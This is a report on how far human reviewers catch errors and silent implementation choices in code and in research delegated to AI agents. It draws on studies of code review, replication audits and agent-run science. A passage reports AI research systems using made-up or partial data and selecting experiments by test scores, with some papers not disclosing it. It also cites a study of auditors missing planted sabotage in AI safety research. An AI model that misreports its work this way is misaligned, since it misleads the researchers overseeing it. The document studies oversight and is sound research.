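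Choices can be spread out in the same way. Suppose an agent tests whether chain-of-thought prompting helps a model. A settings file limits every response to 500 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes). The scoring code, in another file, counts a response without a final answer as wrong. Each choice is defensible on its own.

Without chain of thought, the model answers in a few words and gets 60% of the questions right. With it, the model gets 70% right when it finishes, but a fifth of its responses reach the limit before giving an answer. The measured score is therefore 80% × 70%, or 56%, so the technique appears to make the model worse, though a higher limit could reverse that conclusion.

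A reviewer could read both files attentively and find nothing wrong in either. To notice the problem, she has to remember the limit when she reaches the scoring code and realise that it affects one condition more than the other. If she has read 20 other files in between, she may well miss the connection.

#### Position in the file list

Reviewers also tend to give less attention to files that appear later in a review. The most popular review tools list files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues examined pull requests from 138 popular projects and found that files lower in the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests.

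This could simply mean that the later files had fewer problems, so the researchers ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change with five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and a different one in the last, without telling participants about either. For some participants, they swapped the two files.

One defect was in code that calculated a customer's discount. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only at levels 3 and 4. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) caught the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

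The other defect was a missing instruction that caused the program to double the shipping cost for British customers. In the first file, 26 of 50 participants (52%) caught it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) in the last, a difference small enough to be chance. This is possibly because the defect breaks a visible pattern, as the code for each of the other countries contains the instruction. To find the wrong discount, a reviewer has to compare the code with the written description. If people skip that comparison when their attention fades, those checking experiment code against a specification could miss defects for the same reason. But a single experiment with two defects can't establish this.

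Participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. When the researchers later showed them the defects and asked whether file position had affected their performance, about three quarters said it hadn't. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in *Breaking the Alphabet* and found that 63.9% worried that the default file order might make them miss bugs. But reviewers who accept that attention fades may still not notice when it happens to them.

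The five files together came to about 300 lines at most. An agent that runs dozens of experiments overnight can easily produce many times that much code, and much of what matters to the conclusion may be in a scoring file that comes late in alphabetical order.

The data from the 182 projects provide a much larger but cruder test of whether a file's position matters in practice. Rahman and colleagues looked at more than 750,000 files in pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. If it was, they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation between position and missed bugs was only about 0.02.

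This adds little to the case that position matters. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in change descriptions, and by this method classified more than half of all files as having a hidden bug. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so some of the apparent effect of position could come from size. The experiment is better evidence that order can affect what a reviewer notices. The project data suggest that, across ordinary work, order has a minor influence on which files need fixing later.

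In the same data, files that later needed a bug fix had somewhat higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Reviewers may have sensed which files were difficult, but their comments didn't remove the need for a fix. A comment on a file is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer found what was wrong with it.

#### Knowing what to look for

One way to use reviewers' limited attention better is to tell them what to look for. Fregnan and colleagues recount how Spadini and colleagues tested whether this would make reviewers overlook other kinds of bugs. Spadini's team showed reviewers a change that already had a comment pointing out a bug. The comment reminded reviewers to look for a kind of bug they didn't usually consider and, contrary to what the team expected, didn't make them overlook other kinds.

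A prompt might help with choices too. A reviewer who reads the question "What happens to responses that reach the length limit?" has a reason to look at both the settings file and the scoring code. She no longer has to come up with the question, which was the hardest part. But the experiment covered known types of bug, so it doesn't show how well prompts work for choices.

#### Splitting a change into parts

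If large changes exhaust reviewers' attention, one remedy is to divide them up. di Biase and colleagues tested this with 28 software developers and graduate students, who reviewed about 100 changed lines in a simple arcade game. The change gave one of the enemies a new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Half the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers planted three defects.

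Splitting the change into two pull requests didn't increase the number of defects reviewers found. The 14 participants with the single pull request found 20 defects in total, and the 14 with two found 17, out of a possible 42 for each group. The difference is well within what chance could produce. Both groups took about 14 minutes on average.

The split did seem to reduce false alarms, in which a reviewer reports a problem that isn't there. The group with the single pull request raised six, and the group with the split changes raised one. For example, one participant objected that the code never used a variable, although the program needed it to control how many times a step repeated. The difference was statistically significant, but it comes from only seven comments, and the researchers didn't correct for having run several tests.

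This result is compatible with the evidence that people review small changes better. Everyone in the experiment had the same 100 lines to read, whether or not the change was split, and 100 lines is short enough for one sitting. Splitting might help more with a change of 2,000 lines. With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

Splitting a change can also hide problems that depend on how two parts fit together. If an agent submits its settings in one pull request and its scoring code in another, the reviewer of the second may never see the length limit. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests with about ten files had fewer missed bugs than those with two or three, and they suggest that very small changes may not give reviewers enough context. Their measure of missed bugs is too rough to justify recommending any particular size, but the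 explanation makes sense for experiments. Parts that jointly determine a result belong in the same pull request, even if a programmer would normally put them in separate files.

### What carries over to choices

In the two experiments with planted defects, reviewers caught slightly less than half of them, even though the code was short and every defect was plainly an error. Participants caught a defect in 102 of 212 chances (48%) in the file-order experiment and 37 of 84 (44%) in the splitting experiment. A researcher shouldn't expect to catch most of an agent's consequential choices just by reading its code with ordinary care, especially as AI tools increase the amount of code to review.

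The limits of attention should apply to choices much as they do to errors, because they depend on how people read. A reviewer has less time for each file in a long change, whether the file contains a bug or a debatable scoring rule. Her skill at recognising errors helps less with choices, because she usually recognises an error by comparing the code with a norm, such as a written requirement, a rule of safe programming, or a pattern in the surrounding lines, and a defensible choice is consistent with all of these.

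The discount code from the file-order experiment shows the difference. The code was wrong because the comment above it said that level 2 customers get a discount. If the comment had said only that "established customers" get 10% off, the same code would contain a choice about who counts as established. A reviewer could read every line carefully and find nothing to report, even though that choice might lose the shop many of its level 2 customers. Sun and colleagues turned requirements into choices in the same way for their test of AI monitors.

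The norm also helps people agree about what the reviewer has found. Paul and colleagues counted a security defect as caught only if the author acknowledged it or changed the code in response. Authors sometimes replied "Good catch" or "Oops!" because they could see the defect once someone pointed it out. But when a reviewer questions a scoring rule, the author can reasonably reply that the rule is standard. The two then have to discuss what the study is for, and a busy reviewer may prefer to drop the question.

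Reviewers are used to questioning defensible decisions as well as departures from a norm. Many of their comments about maintainability propose a different way to write code that already works. But although a reviewer can usually see from the code that a function would be easier to follow if it were shorter, she can't see from it whether another scoring rule would reverse the study's conclusion.

Software teams also learn what their reviews missed in a way that researchers usually can't. The Chromium comparison was possible because people later found and reported 239 security defects. Bad choices in a study come to light less readily, so a research team could keep perfect records of its reviews and still not know how many consequential choices the reviews missed. Its reviewers would also get little of the feedback that might help them improve.

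Teams can solve part of this problem by requiring the agent to report certain kinds of choice, even though they can't specify the right answer to every choice in advance. For example, the instructions might tell it to list every rule it uses to exclude data. If its code then drops all responses shorter than ten words and the list doesn't mention this, the omission is an error, even if the rule is reasonable. A reviewer can find it by comparing the list with the code, which is much closer to ordinary code review.

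The checklists used in formal inspection could serve a similar purpose. An item such as "How does the code treat missing answers?" makes the reviewer find out what the code does, even if nothing looks wrong. She could also ask for the files that determine the result to be shown together at the start, instead of in alphabetical order. None of these studies tested such measures on implementation choices. Even with a checklist, she would still have to work out whether a rule on the list matters, and the list wouldn't help her notice a kind of choice that nobody thought to include.

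## What reviewers catch in research code

Reviewers of research code usually have a paper that explains what the code is meant to do, and any mismatch between the two is an error. The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from economics and political science, because leading journals in both fields now require authors to publish their data and code.

### Errors in published studies

The Institute for Replication, which organises re-analyses of published research, led an audit of 110 articles published in 12 of these journals in 2022 and 2023. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports coding errors in about 25% of the articles, not counting minor problems such as a missing software package. In some studies, the code duplicated observations on a large scale. In others, it mislabelled the main treatment for many or all observations,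 or used a different model from the one the article reported.

Most of these journals have a data editor, who checks that the code for an accepted article reproduces its results. This exposes missing files and programs that won't run. But if the code contains an error, running it again gives the same wrong number, so the article passes. The reviewers who judge the research itself rarely see the data or the code.

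Some errors change what a study found. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one from a 2018 paper by Christensen and Timmins. The code assigned zero to people recorded as either white or "other" in a variable for people's colour. Correcting the error significantly changed the major findings.

The true share of articles with errors is probably higher than 25%. The teams may have missed some errors, and only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code that cleaned them. For the rest, the teams could not see how the authors had cleaned the data, a stage where researchers make many decisions about which records to drop.

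The teams also tried reasonable alternatives, such as different control variables or outcome measures. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction. The share was only 45% when the teams changed the outcome measure, though that figure comes from just 96 estimates. An estimate can lose significance without overturning a study's conclusion, and every significant result disappeared in only three studies. Still, some published results depend on choices that the journals' reviewers may not have known about.

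### Seven hours to find the errors

The audit doesn't show what share of the errors the teams caught, because nobody knows how many the articles contained. Measuring that share requires errors that are known in advance. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) uses errors that Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues had found in several published studies during earlier work and had not yet made public. Some were in the data preparation, such as two files merged incorrectly. Others were differences between the code and the article, for instance in the control variables.

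At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers, ranging from master's students to professors, were randomly assigned to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published study, look for coding errors, and propose up to two robustness checks, which are additional analyses that test whether a result is credible. One group of teams worked without AI, and another could use ChatGPT as an assistant. The third group had to do everything through ChatGPT and was not allowed to read the article, the code or the data.

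| | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The teams without AI found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. A major error was one that could in theory affect the claims being tested, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. The differences in how many minor errors the groups found could be due to chance.

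On average, the 103 teams missed 84.6% of the known errors in their studies. After adjusting for differences such as the teams' skills and software, teams led by ChatGPT missed 15.1 percentage points more than teams without AI. AI-assisted teams missed 4.2 points more than teams without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures imply that teams caught roughly 22% of errors without AI, 18% with AI assistance and 7% when ChatGPT led.

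The two AI groups used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were far less capable than current agents, so we can't infer much from their results about what a researcher could achieve with AI today. The 22% figure is more useful, because people's ability to read code has not changed much since 2024.

That rate is about half the catch rate in the two experiments with planted software defects, where participants found 48% and 44% of them. Those participants had a few short files to read, whereas these teams had to check a whole study's data and code against an article. The teams also had little at stake, since everyone became a co-author however well they did. Lack of time was probably not the main problem, because the teams without AI that reproduced the results needed 82 minutes on average, which left more than five hours for the other two tasks.

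Nearly all of the teams without AI reproduced the published numbers from the code, but they missed most of the known errors in it. A researcher who reruns an agent's code and gets the same table therefore learns very little about whether the code is right.

The robustness checks come closer to measuring whether people notice choices, because to propose one, a team has to think of something the authors could have done differently. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new, and relevant to whether the study's method was credible. Every team without AI proposed at least one good check, and 29 of the 33 proposed two, so researchers can readily question something about a study. But to protect a conclusion, a reviewer has to find the particular choices that would change it. The teams could question any part of the study, and Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure whether the checks addressed the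 choices that mattered most.

### Surprising results

The earlier scoring bug suggested that mistakes are more likely to go uncaught when they give the result people expect. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this with 1,036 candidates for research positions at the World Bank, who took a data-analysis test as part of their applications.

The test concerned a fictional trial of a programme that adapts teaching to pupils' level. Candidates first saw the results of six real trials of similar programmes. The effects were all positive, ranging from 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, a unit based on how much pupils' scores vary. When asked to guess the new programme's effect, more than 87% chose a value in that range.

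Each candidate then received data from 480 schools in two states and estimated the programme's effect, first in one state and then in the other. The file recorded pupils' missing test scores as 99. Candidates could see this in the data dictionary, a document that explains what the values in a file mean. Anyone who forgot to remove the 99s treated them as real scores.

Without the 99s, the programme had almost no effect in either state. With them, it seemed to raise scores by about 0.15 standard deviations in one state and lower them by about 0.16 in the other. The researchers randomized which state came first, so about half the candidates who made the mistake would get the expected positive result first and the other half the surprising negative one.

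The main analysis covered 788 candidates who had shown in an earlier question that they could run a regression, the statistical method the task required. Among those whose first question gave the expected result, 7.8% noticed the problem at that point, compared with 8.8% of those whose first question gave the unexpected result. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The second question allowed a more precise comparison because everyone who had missed the 99s now had two contradictory results, and for one group the new result was also unexpected. In that group, about 2% noticed the error for the first time, compared with 0.5% in the other. The difference, about 1.5 percentage points, is an estimate of the share of people who check their work only because a result is unexpected.

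Ferman and Finamor combined the two comparisons and estimated that an unexpected result raised the share of people who noticed the error by 1.41 percentage points, from 7.8% when the result was expected. That 18% increase is the basis for their statement that people are "almost 20% more likely" to detect an error that gives an unexpected result. If surprise had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20. The researchers added the second comparison after the experiment, and the first, which they had planned, isn't convincing alone. The evidence that surprise helps is therefore only moderately strong.

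Surprise would lead about 14 more candidates in 1,000 to find the error, a much smaller effect than "almost 20%" may suggest. More than 900 would miss it either way. Candidates who did better on the first questions noticed the error more often, but surprise affected them no less. Contradictory results hardly helped either. In the group that saw the negative result first, only 0.5% discovered the 99s after the same programme had apparently harmed pupils in one state and helped them in the other.

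#### From missed errors to biased findings

Uneven checking can bias a body of research. Suppose 1,000 studies of programmes that have no effect each contain a coding error. Half the errors make the programme look helpful by 0.15 standard deviations, and half make it look harmful by the same amount. The errors that remain after checking cancel out on average only if researchers catch both kinds equally often.

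At the catch rates from the experiment, reviewers would miss 461 of the falsely positive results and 454 of the falsely negative ones. The average effect across all the studies would be about 0.001 standard deviations instead of zero, which is too small to matter. The bigger problem is that 915 of the 1,000 studies would still be wrong.

If researchers instead caught 20% of the errors that gave an expected result and 60% of those that gave an unexpected one, 400 falsely positive results and 200 falsely negative ones would survive. The average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, and someone who read all the studies would conclude that these programmes help a little. Catch rates might differ this much in real research, where a surprising result can threaten months of work and colleagues will ask about it. The experiment supports the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is this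 large.

Ferman and Finamor suspect that people also check results less carefully when they are the results they want. They are especially concerned about placebo tests, in which a researcher looks for an effect where there should be none, for example on test scores from before a programme began. If a coding error hides an effect, the study seems to pass the test, and the researcher has little reason to look further.

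The candidates had written their own code and had the data in front of them. A researcher who gets a finished table from an agent has fewer chances to see a column with 99s in it. If she checks only the results that look odd, she will probably miss most of the errors in the results that look normal.

### Silent choices in agents' work

People who delegate research to agents describe finding problems in much the same way. Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs lasting from under half an hour to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why.

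The participant whose agent had used a sample of 20 instead of 2,000 found the limit by accident. Another described an experiment that a single incorrect if-statement had invalidated. They caught the mistake only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious, and would probably have missed it if the result had been believable.

A third participant confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later discovered an implementation error that affected the result. Participants said their plans left a lot open, including which hypotheses to prioritise and how to resolve ambiguities. One had watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Another compared the agent's unreported choices to "forks in the road" where it could have gone five different ways and picked one as a matter of taste.

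Interviews like these can't show what share of problems gets caught, because people can only describe the problems they eventually found. Participants who explained how they found an error or a bad setting had either stumbled on it or noticed that something looked implausible. A silent choice that leads to a plausible result may never be noticed either way.

One remedy is to have the agent list its decisions. One participant's agent sometimes did this and gave its reasons, and the participant reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. The rate was similar, 86%, among the 50 analysts whose agent argued for options chosen by coin flip. The participant's agent may well have given good recommendations, but a person who nearly always accepts them isn't providing much of a check.

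#### Choices that the paper leaves out

Silent choices are even harder to find for someone who sees only the finished paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can carry out a whole study and write the paper without human help. The researchers invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. Because the task was new, the systems couldn't have learned the answers from the internet.

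In one test, the researchers secretly corrupted 20% or 30% of the test answers, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had often used only part of the data or made up a new data set, and the finished papers sometimes failed to mention this. It hadn't looked at the test answers in advance.

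Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. According to the logs of one run, the system used a made-up data set to allow faster training or prototyping. That would be a sensible way to try out code, and readers could discount the result if they knew. Without that disclosure, they would assume the reported score came from the data the researchers had supplied.

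The researchers also tested how the systems chose between two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The person who wrote the instructions would not have known that the order mattered, and a reviewer could not have discovered it from any single paper.

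Both systems also let test scores influence which experiments they selected. Researchers are supposed to choose between versions of a method using other data and save the test data for the end, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst results on the other data had the best test score. The system then picked that candidate in 49% of trials, but never with the original scores. If a paper reports only the selected experiment, readers can't tell that there were others.

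### What a reviewer needs to see

Luo and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters by using an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as an auditor. For each of four kinds of flaw, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the flaw. The auditor received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code from the run, and in both cases it received instructions on how to detect the flaw.

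| Flaw | Catch rate, paper alone | False alarm rate, paper alone | Catch rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Use of test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
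| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones. It was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The model and its instructions on what to look for were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the additional records. A more capable model would probably do better with the same records, but no reviewer can reliably identify a choice from a paper that leaves it out.

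The auditor received both the logs and the code, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each helped. The two should help catch different flaws. An auditor can see from the code that a program trained on its test data, and from the logs that the system ran five experiments and reported one.

These results may be better than an auditor would achieve on ordinary projects. The researchers inserted some of the flaws themselves, and when the flaw was training on test data, they changed the logs to match. The auditor also knew which kind of flaw it was looking for. A researcher who opens the records of an overnight run doesn't know which unreported choices to look for, and she may not think to ask whether her agent used all the data.

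False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, where flawed projects may be less common than sound ones. Suppose 10 of 100 projects have a particular flaw. At the overall rates with logs and code, the auditor would flag about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound projects. Someone would have to investigate 35 projects to find the 8 with the flaw, and would still miss the other 2.

People can also miss many flaws when they have complete records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors had the full records of AI safety experiments and 90 minutes for each audit. They fully identified about 17% of the planted flaws.

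## Whether judging a choice takes the expertise needed to make it

Auditors who miss most of the planted flaws in a complete set of records may have run out of time, but they may also not have known enough to recognise the flaws. A reviewer needs to know that a choice had alternatives, understand the particular code and data, and have the judgement to rank the options. The person who makes the choice doesn't always need all three.

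Suppose an agent studies whether spelling mistakes in a question make a language model's medical answers worse. The model sometimes refuses to answer, and the agent's code leaves refusals out of the score. With correct spelling, the model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 72 right. With spelling mistakes, it answers 70 and gets 56 right. Either way it is right on 80% of the questions it answers, so the mistakes seem not to matter. If the code counted refusals as wrong answers, the score would be 72% with correct spelling and 56% with spelling mistakes.

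To question how a line of code treats refusals, a reviewer has to know that researchers can treat them in other ways. An agent can write the line without knowing this by reproducing a common pattern, and a person can do so by following a habit. In this respect, reviewing a choice takes more knowledge than making it.

The reviewer also has to know a fact about these data, that refusals rose from 10 to 30. Someone who wrote the analysis by hand would have had a good chance of noticing it.

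Which option is better depends on the purpose of the study. Dropping refusals makes sense if the study measures how accurate the model's advice is when it gives any, and counting them as wrong makes sense if it measures how much help people get. Anyone can choose badly without this judgement, so the fair comparison is between a reviewer and someone who would have chosen well.

### The case that reviewers need the maker's understanding

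Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build, and that the program and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person who has a theory of something can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is written that way, and how best to change the program when needs change.

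Naur's main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated program, full documentation and written discussions of the design, but in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored features the documentation discussed at length and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

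Naur's point about alternatives is the part of his argument that matters most for implementation choices. He wrote that the other programs that could have produced the same behaviour "exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding". A line that drops refusals doesn't show that they could have been counted instead, so a reviewer has to think of that alternative herself.

But the compiler story also shows how quick a review can be. Group A judged group B's designs with almost none of the work that group B had put into them, because group A already had the theory. A researcher who delegated her experiment still has to acquire the theory behind it.

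Naur thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already understood the program, and that rebuilding that understanding from documentation alone was "strictly impossible". He advised a new team without such people to discard the program and solve the problem from scratch, which might cost no more. For an agent's experiment, this would mean checking the study by redoing it.

That conclusion is too strong for most experiments. Naur relied on two cases that he or people he knew had experienced, both involving large programs maintained for years. The second was a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. An 80-line scoring script has far fewer connections to reconstruct, and a reviewer who only wants to know whether to trust one result doesn't need to be able to extend the program. She also starts with part of the theory, since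 she knows what the study is for.

### The case that reviewers need less

People often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced. A student who can't recall a term may still pick it out of a list. Similarly, a reviewer who would never have thought about refusals may see the problem at once if she reads in a note that the code drops them and could have counted them as wrong. The note supplies the alternatives that Naur found missing from program text, so she can judge the choice without first having to find it.

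Reviewers can also find more defects when they are given a specific procedure for looking. *What Makes Inspections Work?* (Porter and Votta, 1997) describes an experiment in which 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, in teams of three, looked for defects in documents describing what software should do. Some used no set method, some used a checklist, and others used a "scenario", a procedure for detecting one class of defect. Reviewers using scenarios found more defects overall. They were better at finding the defects their procedure targeted and no worse at finding others. Reviewers using a checklist did no better than those with no method.

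This weakens the case for giving reviewers a list of things to consider. An item like "Check the treatment of missing answers" may not help much if the reviewer doesn't know how to check it. A reviewer following a procedure would count the missing answers in each condition, compare the counts, and find the line of code that handles them. Someone with the relevant expertise has to write the procedure, but many reviewers can then use it. The experiment was about defects, though, and a procedure for finding choices might work less well.

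Pointing out a choice doesn't remove the need for judgement, as the coin-flip experiment with the 50 analysts showed. An incomplete list of alternatives can also mislead. If the note about refusals mentions two ways to drop them but no way to count them, a reviewer may think she has considered the whole question.

Someone with less expertise can also judge a choice by its results. One developer interviewed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could verify its behaviour but not its code. Checking behaviour may be enough for a web page, but the result of the spelling study is two scores of 80%, and nothing about them looks wrong. The researcher could run the code on invented data with a known right answer, but this would expose the problem only if she thought to include refusals.

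### What makes some reviewers better

If reviewing takes special expertise, the choice of reviewer should matter a great deal. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) analysed 88 code inspections over 18 months at the telecommunications company Lucent Technologies. For each inspection, they randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four), whether one or two teams would inspect the code, and, if there were two teams, whether the code's author would fix the first team's defects before the second team began. They also drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 people, six of whom were building the software under review and five of whom worked on other projects.

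None of the changes to the procedure had a significant effect on the number of defects found. The size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation between inspections. Code size was the strongest single factor, but the two reviewers together accounted for slightly more of the variation. According to Porter and Votta's summary, the procedure explained only 3%.

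Porter and colleagues had no measure of experience, so their results don't establish that expertise made the difference. Everyone in the pool of reviewers had been with the organisation for at least five years and had received training in inspection. The two reviewers who made the difference were both building the software, but so were four others whose presence had no such effect in the same model. Skill, care or the kind of problem they looked for may have set the two apart. The researchers also picked out these two after seeing the data, which probably exaggerates their influence.

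Porter and Votta report that teams inspecting the same code found few of the same defects. This suggests that reviewers differ in what they notice as well as in how much they notice. A statistician and someone who knows the subject may therefore catch more problems in an experiment than two people with the same training.

#### Familiarity with the code

Reviewers can learn a piece of code without writing it. Across five large Microsoft projects with about 1.5 million review comments, 32% to 37% of comments from people reviewing a file for the first time were useful to its author, compared with 65% to 71% from people who had reviewed it before. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off. Having changed the file also helped in most of the projects, though much less. People who had changed it ten times did no better than those who had changed it once.

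A statistical model classified comments as useful or not, mainly by whether the code's author then changed a nearby line. A comment about a variable's name could therefore count as much as one about a serious bug. Newcomers may also account for part of the difference, because many Microsoft teams ask new developers to review code before they change any, and comments from new employees were the least useful.

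Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, found a different result in a large open-source community. They classified 2,500 review comments by hand and rated the usefulness of each kind of comment using a developer survey with 160 usable responses. Reviewers with more coding experience made more useful comments, but experience with the particular file, as its author or as a reviewer, was not significantly associated with usefulness.

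The two results agree that general experience helps but differ on familiarity with the file. If familiarity matters as much as it seemed to at Microsoft, delegated research has a problem, because an agent may write new code for every run and nobody reviews the same file five times. A research group could reduce this problem by making its agents reuse one scoring program, which reviewers would get to know.

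#### Experience and later defects

The evidence that experienced reviewers prevent defects is even weaker. In the Chromium comparison, people with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a security defect. For each directory, Krutauz and colleagues counted the changes that none of its main contributors had written or approved. In Chrome, this measure of missing expertise helped predict later defects in some releases, but not consistently.

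The experience of the people writing the code was more clearly linked to defects. In the researchers' model of the combined Chrome releases, directories without any minor contributors (people who had each made less than 5% of the changes) had a 25% chance of a later defect. Directories with at least one had a 76% chance. Busy directories tend to have both more contributors and more defects, so this difference doesn't measure how much harm inexperience does. But these data give little support to the idea that an expert reviewer can make up for an author who doesn't know the code.

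### Whether reviewers learn which approvals were wrong

Experience produces expertise only under some conditions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that the situation has to be regular enough to be predictable, and that the person has to have had a chance to learn its regularities. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied experts whose intuition works. Confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether a judgement is right.

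Chess meets both conditions. Strong players differ from weaker ones mostly in that they quickly identify the most promising moves, while mediocre players often don't consider the best ones. A reviewer without enough experience of experiments may similarly compare the agent's choice with one poor alternative because she doesn't know about the good one.

Experts may choose without comparing options, though. Klein and his colleagues found that fire crew commanders usually thought of only one plan, imagined how it would go, and used it if they thought it would work. The researchers had expected them to choose between two. This suggests that experts can choose well without rejecting alternatives. A reviewer who asks an experienced colleague to explain a choice may get a list of reasons that the colleague made up afterwards.

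#### Sample sizes and other research choices

Researchers' intuitions can fail even on a routine choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample size they would use in various realistic situations. When these experts relied on intuition, they chose badly and failed to apply rules they knew. Kahneman and Tversky advised calculating the sample size instead. A reviewer who feels that an agent's sample is large enough is making the same kind of judgement.

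Experts are also inconsistent. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, then built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Unlike a person, who may judge the same case differently on another day, a model applies the same weights every time. Research groups could gain some of this consistency by deciding once how to treat refusals and checking every run against that rule, though this works only for choices that recur.

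#### What a reviewer finds out afterwards

Some research choices are regular enough for people to learn. Codes for missing data and leaks of test data into training, for example, recur often and have fairly predictable effects. The realism of a test environment is less regular, because each study may raise the question in a new form.

Even for regular choices, reviewers get little feedback on what they approve. Suppose a researcher approves 200 choices in a year, and 20 of them are bad enough to make a conclusion wrong. If later work exposes only one of the 20, her apparent failure rate is 0.5%, but her true rate is 10%. She could review for years and become more confident without getting better at judging choices.

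A reviewer learns more when she objects to a choice. If the agent reruns the analysis her way, she can compare the results to see whether her objection mattered. But these reruns cover only choices she already doubted, so they teach her nothing about the kinds she tends to overlook. A research group could help reviewers learn about those by planting known choices in some runs and telling them afterwards which ones they missed.

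Feedback doesn't automatically correct people's confidence, either. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate. Reviewers who learn their overall catch rate may similarly keep trusting their judgement of each run.

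### Whether reviewing skill lasts when people stop writing

Today's reviewers mostly learned by writing code and running experiments themselves, and many now do less of it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people took part both times. Participants reported a shift from creating code to verifying it, and 82% said they spent less time writing code.

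In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 64% of practitioners named loss of skill as a challenge, and the same share named reduced understanding of generated code. Yet 78% relied on manual review to verify such code, and 46% on automated tests. The most common safeguard therefore depends on abilities that most respondents think are at risk. The survey recorded opinions and didn't measure whether anyone's skill had declined.

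Experiments on learning give the worry some support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI assistance available on request, then without help again. Those who asked for assistance did worse once it was removed. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this comparison alone can't prove that the help caused the difference. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) similarly reports that, across controlled experiments, AI often improves performance on the task at hand while later performance without it stays flat or falls. The outcome varies a lot with how people use the AI.

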